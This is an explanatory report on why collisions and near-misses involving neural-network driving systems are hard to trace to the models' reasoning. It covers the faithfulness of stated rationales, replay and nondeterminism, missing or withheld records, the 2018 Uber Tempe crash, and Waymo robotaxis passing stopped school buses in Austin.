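# Why It Is Hard to Attribute Collisions and Near-Misses to the Reasoning of Large Multimodal Models

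## How driving models decide, and what an investigator has to establish

Many cars now use large neural networks to drive or to help a person drive. The behaviour of these programs comes mostly from training on examples, and only in small part from rules that someone wrote. Some are large multimodal models, which process more than one kind of input, such as camera images and text, and a few write out reasons as they drive. After a collision or near-miss, investigators, courts, regulators, insurers and the company that runs the car want to know why it acted as it did, but they cannot read the reason directly from the network's internal computation.

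Suppose a driverless car approaches a crossing at 40 km/h as a woman steps off the kerb. The model logs "pedestrian ahead, slowing", but the car does not slow. She jumps back, and the car passes about a metre from her. This is a near-miss, an event without contact in which a collision was close or the car broke a safety rule.

Wheel-speed and camera records establish what the car did to within small errors, but they leave several possible explanations of why. The model may have planned to brake, and software further down the line may have lost the command. The model may instead have planned a path at constant speed, and the sentence in the log had no bearing on that path. Or the model may choose partly at random among possible paths, and would have braked in nineteen runs out of twenty but did not in this one. The sentence in the log is consistent with all three explanations, but each requires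 a different repair, and a different company may have to pay.

All the cases involve road vehicles. Some have an automated driving system, which does all the driving within set conditions without relying on human supervision. Others have driver assistance, which steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible.

### From sensor data to a path

What an investigator can read after a collision or near-miss depends first on how the designers built the software. The older design is modular, with separate parts for separate jobs. *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a slide deck by Vanhoucke from the robotaxi company Waymo, breaks the task into four questions: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? One part locates the car on a map. Another turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects with positions and labels.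 A third predicts where each object will go, and a planner then chooses the car's trajectory, which is its sequence of future positions. A controller converts the trajectory into steering and braking.

Each stage in this chain passes on data whose meaning people defined in advance. In the near-miss, an investigator could look for an entry labelled "pedestrian", then for her predicted path, then for the planned speed. If the pedestrian is on the list and the planner still held its speed, the fault lies in prediction or planning. This makes faults easier to locate, but the detector is usually a neural network too, so the log can show that it mislabelled her without showing why. Engineers have also had reasons to move away from this design. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* that perception errors grow as they pass down the chain,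 and that hand-designed interfaces cope badly with unusual scenes.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trained network that turns sensor data into a trajectory without readable steps in between. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) explains that this removes the interfaces that let engineers test each part, and that debugging becomes repeated retraining based mainly on guesses. The natural record of such a model's decision is its input and output. Some versions also score many candidate trajectories for collision risk, traffic-light compliance, progress and other criteria, then pick the best. If the car stored those scores, an investigator could learn that the model rated the constant-speed path as safe, but not why.

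The newest design starts from a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, and extends it to output actions. The result is a vision-language-action model. Hu and colleagues write it as

a = H(F(x | θ))

The input x consists of images, the route instruction, the car's own speed and perhaps laser data. F is the vision-language model, and θ is its weights, the numbers set during training. F turns x into an internal summary, and H, the "action head", turns that summary into an action a, such as a list of waypoints (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, each a position the car should reach at a given moment.

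Attribution depends heavily on the kind of action head. In the simplest kind, the model writes its waypoints as text, in the same stream as its reasons. A second kind calculates the numbers directly from the internal summary, a third selects from a set of candidates, and a fourth starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path. With these last three kinds, the stated reasons and the path can be separate products of the same summary. In dual systems, a vision-language model gives advice and a faster planner drives. Waymo's current cars also use this split. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* gives the practical reason for it: vision-language models are too slow for real-time control.

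This design leaves the most readable trace, a written account that this report calls stated reasoning. The account may not reflect how the model reached its decision. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA survey of 171 papers, warns that a model may describe a scene correctly and still output a poor trajectory, and that text can look like reasoning when a separate planner or action head produced the action.

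### EMMA, a model that wrote its path as text

*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how stated reasoning gets into a driving model. It describes a research model made by further training Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, on Waymo's driving data. The model had three inputs: video from cameras all round the car, a route command such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions, written as text. It output future positions, also as text, in ordinary decimal numbers. Training it to predict the path needed no human labels, because the correct answer was where the recorded vehicle had gone next. The internal dataset held about 24 million such examples.

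Like other language models, EMMA produced its answer one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text. The probability of a whole answer O, given the text inputs T and the video V, is a product:

P(O | T, V) = P(o₁ | T, V) × P(o₂ | o₁, T, V) × … × P(oₙ | o₁ … oₙ₋₁, T, V)

Each token depends on the inputs and on the tokens before it. It cannot depend on tokens that the model has not yet written.

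Hwang and colleagues also trained EMMA to give a four-part rationale that described the scene, listed the critical objects with coordinates, described what those objects were doing, and named a driving decision from twelve categories, such as keeping the current low speed. Automated tools generated all the training examples. Other models picked out the objects, Gemini wrote the descriptions, and a simple algorithm computed the decision label from the path the recorded vehicle had taken. The decision label therefore described how the recorded vehicle was driven, and nothing in the procedure compared it with EMMA's own computation.

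Combining the most useful parts of the rationale improved planning by 6.7% over the same model without them. The decision label alone brought a 3.0% improvement and the critical objects 1.5%. The scene description brought no improvement, though Hwang and colleagues valued it for making the model easier to explain. These results show that the part of a log that reads most like an explanation may matter least to the driving. They are averages over a large dataset, however, so they cannot show that a scene description had no effect on a particular drive.

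Once training had settled, it made no significant difference to quality whether EMMA wrote the rationale before or after the waypoints, and Hwang and colleagues suggested writing the waypoints first and stopping early when time is short. By the formula above, a rationale written after the waypoints cannot have caused the path. One written before them could have, but an investigator would have to test whether it did. An investigator could not tell which case applied from a log that kept the rationale and the waypoints but not their order.

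Waymo (2024) presented EMMA as research and listed what it lacked as a standalone driver, including laser and radar input, long-term video memory, and verification of the intermediate steps in its decisions.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation of a language model's output plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either property without the other, so the sentence in the log may convince an investigator without reflecting how the model reached its decision.

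"Pedestrian ahead, slowing" is plausible, and it could be faithful even though the car did not slow. If the model planned to brake and a faulty controller lost the command, the sentence accurately described the model's decision and the fault lay in the controller. If the car had slowed only because the van in front did, the sentence would have been unfaithful, but nobody would have questioned it because it matched both the scene and the car's motion.

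Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by inspection, however careful, whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Instead, people judge whether it sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction about reoffending together with its explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, and a crash inquiry is fairly similar.

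Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is unattainable, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. They would ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model or kind of input. An investigator needs to know how faithful it is for one input on one day. This is hard to establish because, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can still assess faithfulness only through indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree from one task or model to the next.

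For driving, the most direct measure is a counterfactual test, in which researchers change one thing and see whether the output changes. Tang and colleagues propose that changing the stated reasoning should shift the action in a predictable way, while changing irrelevant text should not. Researchers have begun to run tests of this kind on driving models that state their reasons. Tang and colleagues also distinguish between an account that is grounded, meaning it matches the scene, and one that is action-faithful, meaning the action relies on it. In the near-miss, "pedestrian ahead" was certainly grounded, but it may have played no part in what the car did.

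### Why nobody can simply read the weights

An investigator who doubts the model's words can examine the model itself, but a neural network has no line of code that states when to brake at a crossing. In conventional software, an engineer can find that rule and check whether its conditions held. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that with neural networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The designers write a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of weights, a little at a time, until the outputs come close to the recorded ones.

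One might still hope to find the particular weights or units that deal with pedestrians. The obstacle is that single units usually respond to several unrelated things. A network can represent more features than it has units, by giving each feature a pattern spread across many of them, so that one unit may take part in the patterns for a crossing, a wet road and a parked lorry. (That trio is only an illustration.)

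Researchers can undo some of this mixing. Motzkus and Bernhard took the internal summary x that an end-to-end driving model computes just before it scores its candidate trajectories, and trained a second, smaller network to approximate it as

x ≈ Dz

where D is a dictionary with more entries than x has numbers, and z is a list of how strongly each entry is present, nearly all zeros. They then looked at the scenes in which an entry was most active and gave it a name. To check that the entries were more than labels, they suppressed ones that they associated with errors. The model's scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights improved.

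This causal evidence suggests that driving networks are at least partly readable, but an investigator would need more. The dictionary only approximates the model's summary of the scene, and the people who name its entries may misjudge what an entry responds to. The method also starts late in the computation, so it can suggest that the summary contained no pedestrian without showing how she was lost from it. It also requires the model's weights, which outsiders seldom have.

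### Replay, and why the same scene can give a different path

A more modest plan is replay, which means running the same model version on the recorded inputs of an incident, without examining the network's internals. If the car again fails to brake, an investigator can start making changes, such as removing the pedestrian from the image, moving her half a metre, or altering the sentence.

Randomness complicates attribution. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and then, in most uses, picks one at random according to those probabilities, so a path written as text is partly random. In some experiments, EMMA sampled up to 24 candidate trajectories and kept the one with the smallest average distance to the others. If nearly all the candidates brake, the chosen path will almost always brake too. If the model is about equally likely to brake or not, sampling again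 can change the choice. Action heads that produce a path by refining noise can also vary between runs, because they start from a random point.

Computers generate random numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers, so recording it would remove this source of variation. A smaller source remains even when the model always takes the most probable token, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in online language models to this effect. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order of the additions, so the answers vary. The same calculation on the same set-up gives exactly the same result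 each time.

A car's onboard computer does not process other users' requests alongside its own, so its model's outputs should be easier to reproduce than a chatbot's. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) found that a language model running locally, one request at a time and with a fixed seed, replayed exactly. But Shah studied software agents, and a car has other components besides the network. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 runs of one simulated drive with identical settings produced varying results, even without artificial sensor noise. The relative timing of the software's parts varied slightly, and the program that computed the control commands was not itself repeatable. An investigator may therefore be able to replay the network exactly but the whole vehicle only approximately.

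If the random seed is no longer available, replaying the recorded images can only estimate how often the model fails in that scene. A model that brakes in 950 of 1,000 runs fails about one time in twenty, which may be all that a regulator needs to know. But those runs alone can't show that the event happened by chance, because a lost brake command would have looked the same to a bystander.

Replay is also limited because, as Waymo notes, the surrounding traffic in a recording moves but does not react to the car. Once the replayed car brakes where the real one did not, the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would have captured. Replay is therefore best for the first decision in a sequence. Later decisions need a simulation in which the pedestrian and the other cars can react, and the realism of that simulation can itself be disputed.

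### What happened, what produced it, and who answers for it

People who ask why a car did not stop may want different things. They may want the physical events, such as speeds, distances, positions and when the brakes came on. They may want to know which input, component or learned pattern caused the system to act as it did. Or they may want to know who is answerable, and so who must pay, recall the software or lose a permit.

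Investigators can often establish the physical events without access to the model. In the invented near-miss, a roadside camera and the wheel-speed record would be enough, whether a modular system, an end-to-end model or a human was driving. An inquiry can therefore work out what happened without determining what inside the model caused it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, its investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties, and their purpose is not to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. The board may invite companies to help with the technical work, but people who are pursuing litigation or who represent claimants or insurers may not take part, according to an NTSB form for participants.

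It is also possible to decide who is answerable without finding the cause inside the model. If a traffic rule requires a car to yield at a crossing, an authority can check whether it did. If an insurance policy covers whatever the vehicle does, the insurer can pay without knowing how the neural network made its decision. With driver assistance, a person is responsible for watching the road, whatever the software computed.

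The internal cause does matter in some disputes. A claimant may have to prove a particular defect. The operator and a supplier may each say that the other's component failed, and resolving that disagreement depends on whether the model's plan included braking. Engineers also need to know the cause so that they can change the right thing.

### Unreadable, unrecorded or withheld

When the internal cause matters but nobody can find it, people tend to call the model a black box. The phrase covers three obstacles with different remedies.

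One difficulty is that an investigator can have everything, including the model's weights and exact inputs, and still be unable to work out the model's reasons from its computation. Only better research methods can solve this problem.

Missing records are another difficulty. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) rank the evidence in AI systems by how fast it disappears. The intermediate values inside the processor disappear first, because the next request may overwrite them. The full input to the model is usually lost too, unless the system saved it. To replay a decision, an investigator may need the model version, the preprocessing of the inputs, the settings and the random seed. A court order cannot recover data that the car never stored, so the recorder has to be designed to save it before an incident occurs.

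The third is withheld records, which exist but are held by someone else. Weights and training data last for years, but they normally stay with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the effect with a hypothetical incident at a financial firm. The company that made the model can trace the harm to bad training data with high confidence. The firm that used the model reaches medium confidence from its own logs. The outside regulator reaches only low confidence, because it has just the outputs and a model that the maker has since updated. Cooperation or legal compulsion can solve this problem if the holder has kept the version that was running.

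The earlier article *How the machine thinks*, on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguished opacity due to deliberate secrecy, the reader's lack of technical skill, and the nature and scale of machine learning. Secrecy corresponds fairly well to withheld records, and scale to unreadable computation. The list omits missing records, which any account of road vehicles should include because a scene at a crossing lasts a few seconds and nobody can recreate it exactly.

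An investigator can tell the obstacles apart by asking for one specific item. For the near-miss, that item is the trajectory the model planned in the second after it wrote its sentence. If the car never saved the trajectory, the obstacle is a missing record. If the operator saved it but declines to hand it over, the obstacle is legal. If the investigator has it and it shows the car slowing to a stop, the next step is to examine the controller and the brakes. The investigator needs to examine the model's computation, which nobody can yet read, only if the trajectory shows the car continuing straight at 40 km/h.

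## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: what investigators can prove from a readable log

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving test car. The car's software was modular and logged each module's results, so the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could reconstruct how the software had interpreted her in the last six seconds before the crash. Such reconstructions are rare. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, a list updated in April 2026, includes only one other completed case, which involved a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas.

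The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account of the crash. Uber's engineers had fitted a 2017 Volvo XC90 with their own automated driving system, which used a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras. Because the system was still under development, an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when it approached Herzberg at roughly 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit. Street lamps lit the road, and she was crossing it from the left, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

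### What the log recorded

The log belonged to Uber. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company gave investigators a summary of events and, on request, a playback of the sensor data. Investigators used these to build their timeline. Volvo's control modules had also stored several seconds of data, and the speeds and movements matched those in Uber's data, but the software's labels and predictions came only from Uber.

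The timeline gives the car's speed, the label that the software attached to Herzberg, and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
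| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |

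The software planned to steer right around the object 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds, steering around it was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Even a readable log needs interpretation. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, as Fortune (2018) reported them, the sensors identified Herzberg first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and the emergency began 1.3 seconds before impact. The final timeline starts with a radar detection labelled "vehicle" and puts the emergency at 1.2 seconds. Because of a short communication delay, the data do not show whether the car had begun its last planned slowdown before Vasquez took the wheel.

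### Why a new label erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless the object lay directly in the car's path.

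Herzberg's past positions showed that she was walking across the road, but the software used them only while her label stayed the same. When the label changed, the software treated her as a new object with no tracking history, and it had only her current position and whatever goal came with the new label. At 4.2 seconds before impact, for example, it had been detecting her for over a second, yet it predicted that the newly labelled "vehicle" would stay where it was.

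The prediction was wrong even when a label persisted. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had some history to use, but it combined this with the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane. Keeping the history might therefore not have been enough while the label was wrong. The label "pedestrian", which the software never gave her, would have helped more. The software gave pedestrians no explicit goal away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from their observed movement if it kept identifying them as pedestrians.

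The software's prediction 1.2 seconds before impact signaled danger only because the pedestrian was already in the car's lane. The software had again discarded her tracking history, but it classified her as a bicycle, and a bicycle in that lane was an obstacle wherever it moved next.

### The delay before braking

When the software detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second. Uber called this action suppression and told the NTSB that it was meant to prevent false alarms from causing violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The software did not alert her when the second began. At the speeds in the log, the car travelled about 19 metres in that time.

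An emergency was a situation in which preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. If braking within those limits could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car would brake up to the limits. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

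The log alone does not show that the delay caused the death. At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision already required harder braking than the software was allowed to apply. The limit on how quickly braking could increase is enough to make this plausible, since reaching 7 m/s² at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds. Without the delay, but with the same limits, the software could at best have reduced the speed of the impact, and it was not allowed to brake just for that purpose. The software had lost more time earlier, while it was predicting that the pedestrian would stand still or move along the next lane.

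### From log entries to design choices

These intermediate results let investigators trace the failure to specific software design choices. The NTSB concluded that the system predicted Herzberg's path incorrectly because it did not identify her as a pedestrian, discarded her tracking history when it changed her label, and had no goal for crossing away from a crosswalk. It also found that programming the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

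The log also shows why the car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph before impact. The software had planned that deceleration 3.6 seconds before impact because its route included a right turn at the next junction. An investigator with only the speeds could not have told whether the car was slowing for the turn or responding weakly to a person ahead.

Once investigators identify a design choice, engineers can also change it. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, remove the one-second delay and brake hard to soften an impact. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that this version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, which would have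 prevented the crash.

This is good evidence that better software could have handled the scene, but weaker evidence about which change mattered. The NTSB notes that the new version contained other changes. The new version also labelled Herzberg correctly, which the old one never did. A counterfactual test of the tracking rule would have changed that rule alone and left the faulty labels in place, but the NTSB reports no such test.

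Investigators also cannot tell from the log why the system assigned each label. The NTSB writes that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalking. That explains the missing prediction better than the missing pedestrian label, since the NTSB writes in the same report that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks. Something in the sensor data, or in how the classifier processed it, produced "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" in turn. If the classifier was a trained network, investigators could not have read the reason from its computation, but they could still show how the wrong labels affected the rest of the system.

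### A probable cause outside the software

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the decline in attention that tends to follow when people supervise a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB traced all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

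Much of the evidence for this came from outside the driving software. A camera facing Vasquez showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and from about 6 seconds until 1 second before impact. Streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. Investigators combined this evidence with sight lines at the scene and braking tests, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

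Investigators based their findings about Uber on company records and interviews. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its in-car cameras could have revealed phone use, but it rarely reviewed the footage, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's. Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own system drove, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its automatic braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

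The software's failure was well documented, but the NTSB did not name it in the probable cause. The NTSB reasoned that a system under development will fail, so safety depended on the people and procedures meant to catch its failures. That is a reasonable basis for safety recommendations, but another body could use the same timeline to name the defective prediction as the primary cause.

### One log, several answers about responsibility

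The log did little by itself to establish legal responsibility. In March 2019, before the NTSB had finished its investigation, prosecutor Sheila Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that Polk's office gave no further reasons, so it is unknown what part the software's behaviour played in the decision. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB's conclusions could not have decided a civil claim anyway, because US law bars its accident reports from suits for damages over the accidents they cover.

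Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, partly for leaving her without a second employee.

Records narrowed the dispute. Vasquez told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone, while the television programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The phone that investigators believed she was watching was outside the camera's view. Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no trial had to resolve the conflict.

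Responsibility for the crash remained in dispute. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes responsibility for a task, responsibility for causing an event, legal responsibility, and moral responsibility, which means deserving praise or blame. A log like Uber's is most useful for establishing causes. It can show that discarding a tracking history led to a wrong prediction, but causing an event does not necessarily make anyone legally responsible for it. Vasquez's duty to watch the road came from her job, and Uber's duty to supervise her came from operating the test programme. Ryan and colleagues also warn that a human operator can become a "liability sink", who takes the blame for the outputs of other people's system.

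Whether that happened to Vasquez is a matter of judgement. The prosecutor told the court that watching the road was her only job, and the NTSB found that she probably had time to act. But *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) doubts that she had enough support to bear moral responsibility for the crash, whatever her legal position, and points out that the system detected something 5.6 seconds before impact but did not alert her. Both sides can accept the whole timeline, but they disagree about how much a company may rely on a person to watch a machine that usually works.

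### Entries an end-to-end model would not produce

If an end-to-end model had driven the same car, investigators could still have had its speeds, sensor recordings, steering and braking, and the video of Vasquez. They could also have read the model's planned trajectory if the car had saved it. But they would not have had the labels and predicted paths, the two columns that explain the Tempe timeline, or any entries showing when the software discarded Herzberg's history or judged her to be in the car's path.

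The entries for the emergency, the one-second delay and the alert came from explicit braking rules. A car with an end-to-end model could log them only if its designers had kept such rules outside the network. The trajectory would still show the planned slowdown, but no entry would link it to the right turn. An investigator would see a path leading towards Herzberg but could not tell from the log whether the model had mistaken her for a bicycle or failed to detect her.

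## Waymo robotaxis passing stopped school buses in Austin: model, remote human and software fix

Waymo's robotaxi software falls between Uber's modular software and a pure end-to-end model. It relies on large trained networks, but Waymo says it also produces some intermediate results that people can read, between the sensor input and the planned path. Since September 2025, Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children, which is illegal in Texas while a bus displays its stop signals. In the best-documented case, in Austin on 12 January 2026, the car stopped, sent a question to a person in another state, received a wrong answer and drove on.

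### Six vehicles on East Oltorf Street

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB page, describes a westbound school bus that stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street shortly before 8 a.m. to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two driver's-side stop arms were extended. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An unoccupied Waymo Jaguar approached from the opposite direction on the undivided road.

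The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo's software sent a prompt to remote assistance, the staff who advise driverless cars remotely: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, as did the car behind it, but there was no crash.

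The bus had several external cameras, and the NTSB had video of the encounter, so there is little doubt about the physical events. The cause is still open. The NTSB's preliminary page gave a sequence of events and said that the agency was still working on the probable cause. Two days later, School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the NTSB had not made that determination.

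### The model, the agent and the question

The software detected enough to stop the car, but it evidently did not determine whether the bus's signals were active. No public source explains why. After the reply, the software also planned the path the car took past the bus.

The agent gave a false answer, but the NTSB does not report what the agent could see. A strobing lamp is dark part of the time, so a bus's lights might look off in a still image. This is only a possible explanation, though School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo has been testing with the district's buses to better understand their lighting patterns.

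The wording of the question may also have contributed. It covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean that either condition failed. It did not mention the stop arms, which were easier to check than a flashing light. The agent was also asked only for a fact, and the software drew the conclusion. An agent asked "may the car pass this bus?" might have looked for different things.

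It is also unclear how much the reply affected the car's decision. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara (2026), wrote that agents only give advice, which the automated driving system can use or reject. He added that the system may request help even when it could confidently proceed, and that it usually resolves the issue before anyone answers. On that account, the software made the final decision in Austin. But in a filing to California's utilities regulator about a power cut in December 2025, Waymo described cars that requested confirmation at dark traffic lights and waited until an agent responded, so the response worked more like permission than advice.

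The Austin car moved after the "No", which fits the second description. But the order of events does not prove that the reply made the car move, because the software could have resolved the uncertainty itself at about the same time. Engineers could test this by replaying the incident and changing only the reply. If the car stayed put after "Yes" and moved after "No", the reply was decisive. If it moved in both cases, the agent's mistake made no difference. Replay works well here because the question concerns only the car's first movement.

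Waymo probably has most of what such a test needs. McNamara wrote that the company logs every interaction between an agent and a car. Markey had also asked for a description of each crash or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined, saying that incident-level logs were confidential business information and that Markey might publish the letter. The main obstacle for the public is therefore that Waymo withholds the records. The NTSB has a better chance of getting them because Waymo is a party to its investigation.

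Blaming the remote agent alone would be premature until the NTSB reports. Ryan and colleagues worry about human operators taking the blame for a system's outputs, and that worry applies to an agent who had perhaps a few seconds to answer one ambiguous question.

### What Waymo has published about its design

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large "foundation model" with two parts that process the scene. A sensor encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and reacts quickly. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Gemini and then trained further on its own driving data, is meant for rare scenes that need more interpretation. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead. The lane may be physically clear, but the vision-language model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route.

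Both parts feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. The parts exchange much of their information as embeddings, lists of numbers whose meaning the network learned in training and nobody defined. But the model also produces structured outputs, such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. These are closer to the entries that investigators read in Tempe. If the Austin car stored them, they might show whether it identified a school bus and what state it assigned to the lights.

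Waymo's cars may also generate text. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) includes "rationales" and text tokens among the foundation model's outputs, but it does not show whether cars on the road produce or store them.

None of this shows whether the car in Austin used this design. The car had Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, and Waymo's description of the design does not specify which generation uses it. Even if the car had a vision-language model on board, the software may have handled the school bus without using it, because school buses are common.

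A separate onboard validation layer checks the trajectories that the driving model proposes. Waymo says this layer is AI-based, tests each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a hard backstop. On 12 January, though, the car followed a trajectory that broke Texas law. The layer may not have covered the school bus rule, the Austin software may have differed from the published design, or the layer may have applied the rule correctly but with the wrong information that the signals were off. If the driving model and the layer both relied on the agent's "No", the layer could not have caught the model's error. An investigator would therefore want the layer's inputs as well as its output.

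### Why explaining the large model does not explain the car

Waymo's full models are too big to make real-time decisions in a car. The company uses them as "teachers" to train smaller "student" models, a process called distillation, and the students do the driving. Waymo has not published its exact procedure. In the usual method, engineers run the teacher T on a great many scenes x, and then adjust the student's weights φ to minimise

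average over x of d(S(x | φ), T(x))

where S(x | φ) is the student's output for a scene and d measures how far it is from the teacher's.

This trains the student to give similar answers, but the student may reach them differently. Some versions of the method also match a few internal values, and Waymo says its onboard software mirrors the structure of the large model. Even so, the two networks could respond to different features of a scene.

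Suppose that in nearly all the training scenes, a bus with its stop arm out also has its lights flashing. The teacher model might learn to rely on the arm and the student model on the lights, and their outputs would almost always agree. If the student is driving a car that meets a bus whose lights are hidden by glare, it might then fail to stop. An engineer who runs the teacher on the recording would find that it stops because of the arm. This would be a faithful explanation of the teacher's output, but it would not explain why the student drove on.

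An investigator therefore needs the student version that was in the car. Comparing it with the teacher on the same recording would also help. If the teacher stops and the student does not, distillation probably lost something. If both drive on, the causes may still differ. A rationale that the teacher writes about a recorded scene is a post-hoc explanation by a model that was not driving. The same is true of the output of Waymo's "Critic", another model derived from the foundation model, which reviews driving logs and flags poor driving.

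### Waymo's case against pure end-to-end systems

Waymo presents its mixed design partly as an answer to the problem of attribution, arguing that the opacity of pure end-to-end systems risks "black box failures". Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told the news site Axios that such systems cannot meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* gives no test results for this claim, and notes that the standards Waymo recommends favor its own biggest advantage, a long head start. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, and Axios considers the debate unsettled.

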